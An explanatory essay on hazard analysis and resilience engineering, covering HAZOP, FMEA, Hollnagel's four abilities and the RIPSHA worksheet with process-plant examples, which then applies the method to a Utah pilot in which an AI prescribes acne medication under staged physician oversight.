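# Resilience-based hazard analysis of AI systems and the people and organisations that adapt to them

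## Hazards, resilience and adaptation

Hazard analysis is a structured search for a system's hazards, their causes and the safeguards against them. Engineers developed it for chemical plants, aircraft and weapons, and they normally carry it out before harm occurs, while the design can still change. Deployed AI systems are harder to analyse this way because the people who use them, and the organisations that employ those people, change how they work. They may check less, take on more cases or stop practising skills that the system seems to replace. Nobody designed these changes, and some take months to appear. Can analysts find the resulting harms before or during deployment?

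Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a hazard in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* (2019) as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case circumstances. For example, a clinic might use a language model, a program that generates text, to draft replies to patients' messages, which a nurse reads, corrects and sends. A draft with a wrong dose that is about to go out without a proper reading is a hazard, even though it may not cause harm. The patient may spot the mistake, or the dose may be safe for most people and dangerous only for someone with failing kidneys. The definition is useful in practice because the clinic can control which messages it sends, even though it cannot control how vulnerable its patients are.

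A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, procedures and organisations that make it work. In the clinic, the system includes the model, the vendor who updates it, the nurses, the rule that someone reads every draft, and the manager who decides how many messages each nurse handles.

An adaptation is a lasting change in how users or organisations behave, in response to the AI system or its conditions of use. After three months of good drafts from the model, the nurses may read only the opening lines. The manager may see the queue empty sooner and give each nurse more messages. Both changes are reasonable from each person's point of view, but neither appears in the design documents. How much they matter depends on the system's operating mode, such as commissioning, normal use, degraded use, outage or recovery. For example, a nurse who has not written a reply unaided for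 a year may manage well in normal use but struggle during an outage.

### Tracing failures through a design

Three older methods still shape most hazard analysis. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from one unwanted event and works down through its possible causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. For the clinic, the event "patient receives a wrong dose" requires the model to write a wrong dose and the nurse to miss it. Suppose the model does so in 1 draft out of 100 and the nurse misses 1 such error in 20. If the two failures are independent, the analyst multiplies these rates and gets 1 in 2,000.

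In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with the parts of a system, list the ways each part can fail and trace each failure up to its effect on the whole system. They then rank the failures, commonly by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design section by section and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what should happen in each section. Applying "more" to the flow in a pipe gives "more flow", and the team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Applying "less" to the clinic's checking step gives "the nurse reads less of the draft".

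An analyst can include every part in a fault tree and still miscalculate the risk. Suppose the vendor improves the model, so that it errs in only 1 draft out of 200. The nurses notice the improvement, read faster and now miss half of the errors. The risk rises to 1 in 400, five times the earlier figure, although no part has failed. The tree's structure is still correct, but the analyst held the nurses' miss rate fixed while changing the model's error rate, even though the nurses adjust their effort to the performance they observe.

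Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, traces this kind of mistake to the assumption that engineers can take a system apart, study the pieces and add the results together. That works if separating the pieces does not distort what the engineers want to know, and if the interactions are simple and fully known. Leveson's counterexample is a real hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a medicine before surgery, and the patient's outcome suffered. The nurse had never given that medicine in similar cases, and no harm had followed, but this operation was new to the hospital and required it. Nobody told the nurse, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving the medicine. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, because earlier operations had not needed it. The electronic record did not specify whose task it was or make it easy to see that the dose was missing.

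An FMEA of that ward would have had few failures to analyse, since the record system and the handover both ran as their designers intended. Leveson goes further, arguing that FMEA cannot handle complex systems at all and that other industries are phasing it out just as healthcare adopts it. Leveson also originated a competing method, STPA, which looks for unsafe commands and the reasons a controller might give them. The hospital case is good evidence that harm can come from interactions alone. But it comes from an investigation after the event, the third of its kind there, so it is much weaker evidence that analysts would have found the danger beforehand.

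Interactions matter even when a part breaks. In January 2000 the assembly that held the horizontal stabiliser of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 failed, and the plane crashed, killing all 88 people on board. Patriarca (2021) recounts in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management* that the accident report also described organisational practices, strategic decisions and regulatory gaps that people had come to accept as normal over the years. Safety researchers call this drift, a gradual loss of safety margin through small changes that each seem reasonable.

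The problem affects HAZOP less than FMEA, because a deviation can occur without a broken part. But a team can only look for deviations from the description of the work it is given, which usually covers equipment and process flows. RIPSHA, a recent extension of HAZOP, adds people, procedures and management.

### The origin and four abilities of resilience engineering

By the 1980s, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, investigators were writing as much about management as about machinery. Resilience engineering grew out of the feeling that safety methods had not kept up. The preface to *Safety-II in Practice* dates the first noted use of the term to a talk that David Woods, a researcher in cognitive systems, gave to NASA in 2000 after a series of space accidents. In October 2004, fourteen researchers met in the Swedish town of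 Söderköping for the first symposium. Woods, Leveson and the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel edited the book that followed in 2006, *Resilience Engineering*. In its prologue, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had always dominated safety work. The book's central claim was that failure results from the same adjustments people must make to cope with a complicated world. Time and resources are finite, so these adjustments are always approximate and sometimes wrong.

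In this tradition, resilience is a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance and keep doing what is needed. *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) divides it into four abilities.

Anticipating means looking beyond current operations to changes in demand, technology or law. For the clinic, it would include asking how a year of machine drafting affects a new nurse's training. Monitoring means watching the organisation's own performance and its surroundings for early signs of trouble. Patient complaints arrive too late for this. The time nurses spend reading each draft might be a useful indicator, provided someone has established that nurses miss more errors when they read for less time. Hollnagel warns that organisations with a poor understanding of their own workings choose indicators by spurious correlation. Responding requires people to detect an event,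 judge that it matters, know what to do and have the means to do it. Learning has happened only if behaviour changes afterwards. People learn little from rare events because they have few chances to confirm a lesson, so Hollnagel studies ordinary successful work as well as accidents.

Hollnagel thinks all organisations put some effort into responding and very few put serious effort into anticipating. This is plausible, though Hollnagel cites no survey for it. Hollnagel also claims that a resilient organisation must be safe, because nothing can go right and wrong at the same time. This is less convincing. Leveson's counterexample is a chemical plant that meets its daily production quota while polluting its surroundings. Similarly, the clinic could answer every message on time and send out more wrong doses than before. Judging an adaptation by whether the work gets done would miss this kind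 of harm.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

People do work differently from how procedures and designers describe it. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) call the description work-as-imagined and the practice work-as-done. In one of their healthcare examples, an emergency doctor who read and applied a guideline of fifty or more pages for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force, and would come to a halt if staff tried to follow all of them all the time. Staff therefore select, shorten and reorder procedures. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that work usually goes well because of these adjustments, that the same adjustments sometimes combine to cause harm, and that managers who try to eliminate them will prevent good results as well as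 bad ones. Analysts can use FRAM, a method Hollnagel developed, to look for harm arising from combinations of adjustments.

Leveson accepts that people depart from procedure, usually for good reasons, but disputes how much can be learned from work that goes well. Someone who skips a step and sees no harm comes to believe that skipping it is safe, and the belief grows stronger each time until conditions change. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a patient received a massive overdose. Leveson attributes the overdose to a design flaw together with changes in the operator's behaviour over time. The clinic's nurses are in a similar position. An observer who watched them skim drafts for a month would learn how they work, but little about how much safety margin they had left.

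According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson thinks depending on human adaptation is dangerous, while resilience engineers think it is inevitable. Leveson takes a milder position in a later text, which says that designers must allow people to be flexible and give them accurate information in time to act on it. On that reading, the two sides can share a good deal of practical work. An analyst can list the adjustments a system relies on and check whether the people who make them have the information and time they need.

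Timing is a further obstacle for AI. Before deployment, nobody has worked with the system, so there is no work-as-done to observe. The analyst can study how staff do the job without it, or watch a trial, but has to imagine the habits they will have settled into a year later. An analysis during deployment can draw on real practice, though some of the adaptations will have become routine by then.

### What resilience means

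The meaning of "resilience" is disputed. Woods (2015) sorted the term's technical uses into four concepts, and an analyst needs different evidence for each.

| Concept | What the analyst examines | In the imaginary clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | How a system returns to its earlier state after damage | How soon nurses clear the backlog after an outage |
| Robustness | The range of disturbances that a system can absorb | Whether a backup model takes over when the main one fails |
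| Graceful extensibility | What people can draw on when a surprise exceeds that range | Who would notice that an update had changed how drafts state doses, and whether that person may slow the queue |
| Sustained adaptability | Whether a network of people and organisations can keep adapting as conditions change | Whether nurses still get practice at writing replies, and whether the vendor warns the clinic of changes |

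Rebound and robustness suit disturbances that someone can describe in advance, but Woods is interested in surprise. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods argues that every system has finite resources and therefore a boundary on what it can handle, and that those in charge usually misjudge where it lies. A brittle system collapses quickly once events push it past that boundary. The quantity to watch is how close a system is to saturation, the point at which demand uses up its capacity to respond. A clinic that uses all the time it saves to handle extra messages has moved closer to saturation, even though its figures for ordinary days improve.

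Woods describes three ways in which the capacity to stretch breaks down. Disturbances can pile up faster than people can respond. Groups can work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goal but making the others' harder to meet, as when a manager's target for speed reduces the time nurses have for checking. People can also keep using an approach that no longer fits the situation, as nurses would if they still looked for the typical errors of last year's model. Woods draws these patterns from case studies, including hospital emergency departments, military history and the Columbia shuttle accident. An analyst can use the patterns to decide what to look for in a new system, but they don't provide a tested figure for how near the system is to its limit.

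Researchers now study the confusion over the word itself. In January 2026, Vert and Sharpanskykh published *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, a review of 88 review papers from which they extracted 484 definitions and conceptualisations of resilience. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because they kept near-duplicates, and even identical definitions when these came from different authors. Of the entries, 97% treat resilience as a process or its consequences, and 93% mention some unwanted event, for which the literature has 281 different expressions. Vert and Sharpanskykh conclude that most of the definitions complement one another and that the field is closer to consensus than its disputes suggest.

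The consensus is real but too general to tell an analyst where to look, since almost any safety measure consists of action against something bad. The remaining differences have practical consequences. Only 54% of the entries name something of value that the system should preserve, such as a function or a level of performance. The choice of what to preserve matters a great deal for the clinic, because a change in working habits can keep replies fast while making them less accurate. Vert and Sharpanskykh also found 63 occurrences of "after" and 25 of "during" in the definitions that specify when people should act, which fits a literature focused largely on recovery.

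Suppose that after an outage the clinic returns to its usual rate of replies within a day by shortening the nurses' check, and then keeps the shorter check. An analyst who defines resilience as rebound will record a success, but one who defines it as the capacity to adapt to surprise will want to know what the longer check used to catch and who would catch it now.

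## How resilience-based process hazard analysis works

Resilience-based integrated process systems hazard analysis (RIPSHA) gives engineering teams a worksheet for applying the concept of resilience. Researchers at Texas A&M University designed it for chemical plants. Jain, Rogers and colleagues (2017) presented the first version in *Integrated Process Systems Hazard Analysis (IPSHA)*. They built on HAZOP because it is the most widely used method of its kind in their industry. They argued that conventional analyses tend to overlook shift handovers, downtime, and operating and maintenance procedures.

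A longer treatment followed in two parts. Part I of *A Resilience-based Integrated Process Systems Hazard Analysis (RIPSHA) approach* (Jain, Rogers and colleagues, 2018) covers the plant, and Part II (Pasman, Rogers and colleagues, 2018) covers its management. The developers then reviewed about ten years of their work in *Resilience of Process Plant* (2020) and acknowledged that much remained to be done.

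The method's developers define resilience much as resilience engineers do, and they adapted Hollnagel's four abilities into four aspects of resilience for process plants. Early detection means recognising weak signals that could precede an accident, such as frequent alarms or a vibrating pump. Error-tolerant design means building the plant so that a mistake or a failed part does not easily upset it, even if it then runs less efficiently. Plasticity concerns how people and the organisation behave as the plant moves from normal running into an upset. The developers also call it resistive flexibility, because people need to think flexibly but resist jumping to conclusions. Recoverability is how quickly the plant returns to normal, which depends first on emergency response and later on spare equipment, reserve staff and money. Learning is one of Hollnagel's abilities, but the developers did not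 make it a separate aspect.

### Layers, subsystems and modes

A RIPSHA team examines two layers. The plant layer has three subsystems: the equipment, the people who operate it, and the procedures for operating and maintaining it. The management layer includes safety culture and leadership, operational discipline, and the process safety systems that keep the barriers against accidents in working order.

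The analysis should include managers because safeguards deteriorate. A high-level alarm protects a tank only if someone tests it, repairs it promptly and responds when it sounds. Jain and colleagues argue that conventional methods tend to overlook how people and organisations affect the health of safeguards. This is the method's most useful idea for studying adaptation, because a safeguard can look the same on a drawing for years while people do less and less of the work that keeps it effective.

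The developers have demonstrated the management layer less fully. In 2017 it was unfinished, and they gave only a brief example, in which an organisation fails to put safety first when it weighs performance and people become less vigilant about risk. In 2018 Pasman and colleagues supplied worksheets and guidewords and tried them on a tank explosion. A known accident is an easy test because the analysts already know which management failures to look for. The developers also acknowledge that companies usually measure culture with staff surveys, which capture current attitudes more easily than deeper values.

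The team also chooses a mode. Design mode covers the plant's design and the checks made at commissioning. Normal operations covers steady running, and transient operations covers changes from one state to another, such as start-up, shutdown or a change of catalyst. Transient operations are rare and depend heavily on human intervention. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many incidents happened during them, although analysts have paid them less attention than normal running. There is no separate mode for a plant that runs for months with a fault or without one of its usual systems.

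### The seven steps

First, the company forms a team of the usual HAZOP members and others who suit the mode being studied. A design study needs the engineer who designs the operators' screens and controls, a human factors engineer, and an experienced operator from a similar plant. A start-up study needs someone who has field experience of start-ups. Second, the leaders write a charter with the team's tasks and the boundaries of the process. Third, the team collects documents, including drawings, procedures, operating limits, safety data on the materials, records of changes since the last analysis, and reports of incidents and near misses. If the documents have serious deficiencies, the team must stop work and ask for better ones.

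This rule keeps the team from analysing an outdated version of the plant. But the documents on the list mostly describe work-as-imagined. The team learns about work-as-done from the incident reports and from whatever its operators choose to share.

In the fourth step the team reviews each subsystem with guidewords. In the fifth it records its findings in precise wording and makes an individual accountable for each one. In the sixth it makes recommendations that match the degree of risk and tells everyone whose work they affect, including the emergency response team. In the last step, closure, managers must accept, modify or reject every recommendation in writing and set a completion date for those they accept. Analysts working on the management layer are meant to check that this happens in good time. In their 2020 review, the developers cite an experienced risk analyst who looked back at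 accidents in plants he had assessed and found that managers' failure to follow his recommendations had contributed a good deal.

### The start-up of a gas tank

The team fills in each row of the worksheet from left to right. They combine a parameter, such as "purging", with a guideword, such as "wrong medium", to get a deviation, then write down a cause and a consequence. Next they rate the severity and likelihood of the consequence as if the plant had no safeguards, and use the two ratings to get a risk rank. They then list the existing safeguards and repeat the ratings with those safeguards in place. Finally, they record a recommendation and the person responsible for it.

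For equipment, the team uses ordinary HAZOP guidewords. For people, Jain and colleagues suggest guidewords such as "missing", "mistimed" and "skipped", which the team applies to operators, actions, training, alarms and so on. For procedures, the guidewords follow a maintenance job from the work permit to the restart. The team considers, for instance, whether someone might test for gas in the wrong place, leave a warning tag on a valve, or forget to restore an automatic trip.

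Jain and colleagues demonstrate the method on a generic storage tank for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas cooled to a liquid at about −162°C. The worksheet covers only the tank's start-up. In the table below, S stands for severity, L for likelihood and R for risk rank.

| Subsystem | Deviation and cause | Consequence | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Recommendation and who acts |
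|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Incomplete clean-up; crew does not follow the procedure | Damage to pumps and valves | S2, L2, R2 | S3, L1, R2 | Clean properly and remove foreign particles; commissioning and construction engineer |
| Procedure | Improper drying; hurried planning | Water freezes in valves, pumps and pipes | S3, L2, R3 | S2, L1, R1 | None |
| Procedure | Wrong purge gas; lack of knowledge | The gas freezes | S3, L1, R2 | No safeguards; unchanged | Check the gas's temperature and dryness; process engineer |
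| Procedure | Inadequate cooling; no analysis of cooling criteria | Stress in the pipes | S3, L2, R3 | No safeguards; unchanged | Cool large pipes with cold vapour; commissioning engineer |
| Equipment | High flow; operator starts the normal and spare pumps together | Overfilling | S4, L1, R3 | S3, L1, R2 | Interlock to prevent both pumps running; instrument and control engineer |
| People | Missed message between field and control room; procedure not followed or faulty equipment | Problems in clean-up or purging | S3, L2, R3 | No safeguards; unchanged | Communication protocol and checklists; operations and commissioning team |

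Every entry in the table fits a simple rule:

R = S + L − 2

The purging row shows what a team can gain by studying start-up separately. Natural gas can ignite when it makes up between 5% and 15% of the air around it, so the crew flushes the air out of the tank with another gas before adding any fuel. If that gas freezes at LNG temperatures, the start-up will go wrong even if every valve and pump is working properly. A team that studied only normal running would have no reason to consider this, because nobody purges a tank that is already in service.

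In the overfilling row, an operator accidentally starts the spare pump while the normal one is running. A level alarm and a pressure indicator lower the severity but not the likelihood, since neither prevents the mistake. The recommended interlock would prevent it, however tired or busy the operator was. The row is listed under equipment, although its cause is a human action. Such overlaps between categories do little harm as long as someone records the scenario.

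The missed message connects the subsystems because it can lead to a bad clean-up or a bad purge. According to Jain and colleagues, the plant layer captures interactions between subsystems as well as deviations within them. In this example, the interaction appears only as a few words in one consequence cell. The team rates the missed message and the wrong gas separately, and no row covers a field operator who notices the wrong gas but cannot get through to the control room. HAZOP deals with individual events more than with combinations, which *Risk assessment methods for process safety, process security and resilience* (Ab Rahim, Reniers and colleagues, 2024), a review of 89 papers, lists as a weakness. RIPSHA shares much of this weakness because it keeps HAZOP's rows.

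In the clean-up row, the worksheet gives an incomplete clean-up a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 2 before safeguards are counted. After drains at the low points of the pipework and caps on the pipe ends are counted, the severity rises to 3 and the likelihood falls to 1. The risk rank stays at 2, which is puzzling because the safeguards seem to achieve nothing. The rank would have fallen to 1 if the severity had stayed the same.

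Jain and colleagues do not explain the change. It may be a mistake, since it is not obvious how drains and caps could make debris more damaging. But a safeguard can make an accident worse by changing what people do. A crew that trusts the end caps may stop inspecting the pipes, and any debris that gets in will then stay until it wrecks a pump. Readers cannot tell from the row which explanation is right, because the worksheet has no column for how people respond to a safeguard. The drying row is similarly puzzling. Detailed procedures and good records lower the severity as well as the likelihood, though it is hard to see how a record would make ice less harmful to a valve.

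### Indicators and the survey behind them

The developers want a plant to keep measuring its resilience after the analysis ends. They propose 24 indicators, grouped by aspect, and the 2020 review describes how a team takes keywords from these indicators to use as worksheet parameters.

| Aspect | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Early detection (7) | Alarm rate; containment tests outside acceptable limits; unplanned maintenance jobs lasting over an hour; vibration and leak data; near misses; minor losses of containment; unplanned shutdowns |
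| Error-tolerant design (3) | Demands on safety systems; share of time outside design limits; share of changes that go through the formal change procedure |
| Plasticity (12) | Hazard evaluations completed; safety actions closed; training completed on schedule; procedures reviewed on schedule; compliance with work permits; inspection of safety-critical equipment; handling of its deficiencies; compliance with change and pre-start-up reviews; fatigue management; maintenance backlog; shift handover violations; communications about lessons from incidents |
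| Recoverability (2) | Tests of emergency systems and procedures; emergency drills |

Half of the indicators belong to plasticity and only two to recoverability. Jain and colleagues also label each suggested guideword for people and procedures with the indicator it is based on. Nearly all of these labels are plasticity indicators, one is a recoverability indicator, and none is an indicator of error-tolerant design.

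To weight the indicators, the developers surveyed people in industry, academia and government about a slightly longer list of 26. Of the 251 respondents, 85% worked in industry or as consultants to it, and 72% had experience in process safety. Each respondent graded the indicators from 1 (unnecessary) to 4 (essential). The developers then set weights for three phases of a disturbance: avoiding it, surviving it and recovering from it.

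Near misses scored highest for avoidance, managers' response to deficiencies in safety-critical equipment for survival, and successful tests of emergency systems for recovery. The lowest scores went to communications about lessons from incidents, changes made through the formal change procedure, and shift handover violations. The developers call this result somewhat surprising. It is also awkward for them, because overlooked shift handovers were among their reasons for inventing the method.

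The developers report that the answers were statistically reliable and internally consistent, which means that the questionnaire measured opinion well. These results do not show whether plants with better scores have fewer accidents, and respondents may well give low marks to whatever their own companies neglect.

The developers applied the weights to a real accident. In August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at the Chevron refinery in Richmond, California. The fire that followed lightly injured six employees, and 15,000 residents sought medical attention. The developers calculated the refinery's resilience performance index, which is its actual weighted score divided by the score expected in a satisfactory state. A value of 1 is satisfactory and anything below 0.5 is poor. All the scores for the period before the fire were well below 0.5. The lowest were for social indicators related to safety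 and maintenance, and the highest was for emergency drills. The result is encouraging, but the developers scored the refinery from an investigation report that already described what had gone wrong. A stronger test would score many refineries in advance, including some that never go on to have a fire.

### Counting delay as a kind of failure

Jain and colleagues also propose a way to measure how organisations weaken their own safeguards. Engineers usually describe a safety device by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when someone needs it. They often count only random breakdowns. Jain and colleagues argue that the device may also be out of service for testing or repair, or may stay broken because a spare part or an approval is late. They add the three contributions to get what they call unavailability on demand:

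unavailability = random failure + testing and maintenance + supply and administrative delay

In this invented example, a backup pump fails to start in 1% of attempts. It is also out of service for tests and repairs about 4 days a year (1.1% of the time) and while waiting for parts and signatures for another 15 days (4.1%). Adding these percentages, an approximation that works when all three are small, gives about a 6.2% chance that the pump will be unavailable when needed. This is about six times the figure for random failure alone. Keeping more spare parts in stock could cut the total by more than half, whereas a more reliable pump would reduce it by at most 1 percentage point.

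Organisations also affect the total indirectly, since poorly trained technicians do repairs more slowly and less well. In a later study of a cooling tower, the developers modelled this by calculating downtime partly from the share of inspections, maintenance procedures and training sessions that the plant had completed. The measure reflects slow organisational change better than the worksheet does. If a company cut its stock of spare parts each year, the third term would grow even though every pump was as reliable as before. The worksheet has no cell for this calculation, so a team has to do it separately and use the result in its likelihood ratings.

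### The model of a plastics reactor

The developers' most mathematical case is a model of a reactor that makes polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a common plastic, in batches. The reaction releases heat. If the cooling or stirring fails, the mixture gets hotter and reacts faster, which releases more heat, and the pressure may burst the vessel. The raw material is toxic and flammable. The model is part of the wider framework from which RIPSHA comes, and it estimates the probability of such a runaway reaction from physical readings and indicators of how well people are running the plant.

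The developers first list the events that could trigger a runaway, such as a failed stirrer, a failed cooling pump, wrong quantities of ingredients, or mistakes in operation or maintenance. They then build a statistical model for cooling, stirring and charging. For the temperature T of the cooling medium, the model has roughly this form:

T = μ + ν(X) + α + ε

Here μ is the historical average, ν(X) is a weighted sum of the resilience indicators, α is a random effect, and ε is variation from unknown sources. The analysis is Bayesian, so the developers started with a prior estimate of the unknown quantities and revised it in proportion to how well each possible value explained one year of hourly readings. They approximated the revised estimate, called the posterior, by drawing many random samples from it.

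For the stirrer, they use the electric current that feeds it, I₁, and the number of unplanned maintenance jobs, I₂. They combine two patterns:

f(I₁, I₂) = p f₁(I₁, I₂) + (1 − p) f₂(I₁, I₂)

f₁ describes the readings expected from a failing stirrer, f₂ those expected from a working one, and p is the probability of failure. The resilience indicators change the scale of the readings of current in f₁. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p starts at 2% and the plant records a combination of maintenance jobs and current that is 30 times as likely with a failing stirrer as with a working one. The probability that the stirrer is failing rises to (0.02 × 30) / (0.02 × 30 + 0.98), or about 38%.

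Some social indicators, such as coordination, have to be calculated. The developers use one table of which worker has which task and another of which task depends on which. Multiplying the two shows which tasks each worker depends on, and multiplying the result by the transpose of the first table shows which workers need to coordinate. For example, if one worker charges the reactor and another sets the cooling according to the charge, the calculation will show that the second needs to hear from the first. An analyst needs to observe the shift to fill in the tables accurately, because job descriptions reflect how managers imagine the work is coordinated.

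In a second study, the developers added a simulation of the chemistry, varied all the inputs at once to see which mattered most, and looked for the most profitable settings that stayed within safe limits.

This approach is attractive because poor maintenance can raise the estimated risk before anything breaks. The developers go too far when they also say that it overcomes the problem of scenarios that a HAZOP misses, because their list of triggers comes from experience and simulation, and a trigger missing from the list gets no model of its own. An unknown cause might still produce an odd temperature, but the model would not identify the cause. The 2020 review gives no figures for runaways predicted or false alarms raised. The model also relies on the indicators keeping their meaning. If technicians start recording unplanned jobs as planned because their managers dislike unplanned work, I₂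 will fall and the stirrer will seem to be in better condition than it is.

### Untested threats and unrecorded adaptations

In 2017, Jain and colleagues listed the analysis of both internal and external disruptions among the method's benefits, but in 2020 the developers wrote that their cases covered only internal threats and left out error-tolerant design and the details of recovery. Two of the four aspects have therefore had little testing, and the cases do not show how well the method copes with an earthquake, a cyberattack or a failure of the public power supply. The developers say their largest problem is validation, together with the lack of experience in real plants, and they think the concept needs much more work before it is mature.

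In an outside review, Ab Rahim and colleagues consider RIPSHA one of five promising methods for a broad analysis of safety and resilience, but they found no quantitative comparison with other hazard analysis methods. They also warn that it requires a lot of labour, data and expert judgement. All three works they cite on RIPSHA are by its developers. *Developing Resilience-Oriented Indicators for Integrated Process Safety and Process Security Risk Management* (Ab Rahim, Reniers and Yang, 2025) follows up on the gap in coverage of external threats by proposing indicators for security as well as safety.

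The guidewords for people have a gap that matters more for adaptation. Most of them describe departures from procedure, such as a missing operator, a mistimed action or a skipped alarm. The exception is a parameter called "detail", whose guidewords "more", "less" and "other than" can describe work that differs from the procedure without being plainly wrong.

Suppose the radios at the gas tank keep cutting out, and the crew start confirming every message with a hand signal, which makes the start-up safer. The nearest worksheet entry is a communication that does not follow the procedure, and the recommendation in the published example is to establish a protocol and follow it. A team that applied this mechanically could end a useful habit. No guideword prompts the team to find out why the crew use hand signals, repair the radios and perhaps write the signals into the procedure, as a thoughtful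 team would.

Plasticity is the aspect meant to cover flexibility, but its indicators don't show whether people adapt well. They mostly count completed routines, such as training on schedule and permits in order, so a plant could score full marks without anyone there having coped with a surprise. The routines do help in an emergency, because rested and trained people with working equipment have more to draw on.

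The most recent extension of the idea has the same bias. In *Incorporating Resilience into HAZOP to Enhance Process Safety in Industrial Facilities*, Almousa, Hoseyni and Cordiner (2025) build the four aspects into HAZOP and apply them to a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Their guidewords for people again mostly describe lapses, such as "lack", "overlook" and "missed". For a pump that operators have maintained badly, they recommend having a supervisor watch critical work and giving the operators a development programme. They do not ask whether the operators had a reason, such as a maintenance schedule that left too little time for the job. They leave natural hazards, numerical measures and tracking over time to future research.

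Gradual change is harder to record than a useful habit, because each row has a single likelihood that reflects the team's view on the day of the meeting. If a shift handover shrinks from fifteen minutes to ten and then to five over a year, there may never be a handover that counts as missing. The developers of RIPSHA suggest updating the indicators regularly, tracking their moving averages, and checking every five years or so for changes in conditions, but they say they could give only an indication of how to do this. Some indicators, such as a count of handover violations, may also miss the change. Once five minutes seems normal, supervisors may stop recording short handovers as violations, and the count will improve as the handovers get worse.

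## Applying the worksheet to a deployed AI system

Nobody seems to have published an application of RIPSHA to an AI system. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center's *List of Center Publications for Resilient Engineered Systems*, from the developers' institution, groups the RIPSHA papers with other work on process plants. Researchers have adapted related methods to AI. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with machine-learning components and addresses security threats and the role of data in development. It calls conventional HAZOP and its older software variants obsolete for such systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) proposes a process-oriented hazard analysis for AI that does not use RIPSHA.

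The worksheet below, for a pilot of AI prescribing in Utah, is therefore an illustration. The facts about the pilot come from published documents and news reports, but the hazards are hypothetical and the ratings are invented.

### From plant to AI service

Most parts of RIPSHA have a counterpart in a deployed AI system.

| In RIPSHA | In a deployed AI system | In the Utah pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The model, the data it receives, the interface and links to other systems | Face scan, questionnaire, software that scores acne and picks a drug, link to the pharmacy |
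| Operators | Users, reviewers and other affected people | Patients, reviewing physicians, pharmacists, clinicians who take over difficult cases |
| Procedures | Rules for use, review, escalation and updates | Exclusions, three stages of review, weekly check-ins, reports of adverse events |
| Management | The deployer, the supplier and any regulator | Nolla Health, companies that supply its software or hosting, two state agencies |
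| Transient operations | Launch, updates, changes of oversight, restart after an outage | The same, including each reduction in physicians' review |

A HAZOP team divides a plant into sections along its pipes. For an AI service, a team can follow a case from when a user enters information until someone acts on the output and sees the result.

The people fit the worksheet less well than the equipment does. A plant's operators are employees whom the company selects, trains and supervises. Patients are customers who both operate the system and suffer if it goes wrong. They also want something from it, so they may change their answers to get past a questionnaire. Some of the people affected never use the system, such as a sister who borrows a patient's cream.

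Management may be spread over several companies. The supplier of a model can change it without the deployer's staff noticing, while only the deployer sees what happens to users afterwards. RIPSHA's rule that every recommendation needs a responsible individual helps here. If the only person who could carry out a recommendation works for the supplier, the deployer needs to invite that person to the analysis or get a commitment written into the contract.

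### Utah's acne pilot

Utah normally requires a licensed clinician to prescribe drugs. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state waived this requirement in October 2026 for Nolla Health, whose app treats acne in adults without a doctor's visit.

Patients verify their identity, give consent, answer questions about their health and scan their face from five angles. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the software rates how oily the skin is and scores the acne from clear to severe. It then uses the score and the patient's health details to choose one of eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication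 in Utah* reported that the pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs, and patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system. Patients also have weekly check-ins. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical advisor explained that patients who are not getting the results they want move to a clinician.

Physicians' oversight loosens in three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving an escalation or a side effect.

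The change does not happen automatically at patient 101. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Before each change, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the app and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds the condition that the app must not have missed any "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should be referred to a physician at once.

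The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and limits the company to the service described in its proposal. The company and both state agencies must sign any changes to the proposal. The company must have a plan for monitoring and minimising identified and potential risks, so a hazard analysis would suit the agreement's terms.

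An earlier dispute shaped how the pilot is run. Utah had let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions, and the state's Medical Licensing Board protested that nobody had consulted it. The state kept that pilot but removed two drugs from it. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state has also brought in outside evaluators for its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

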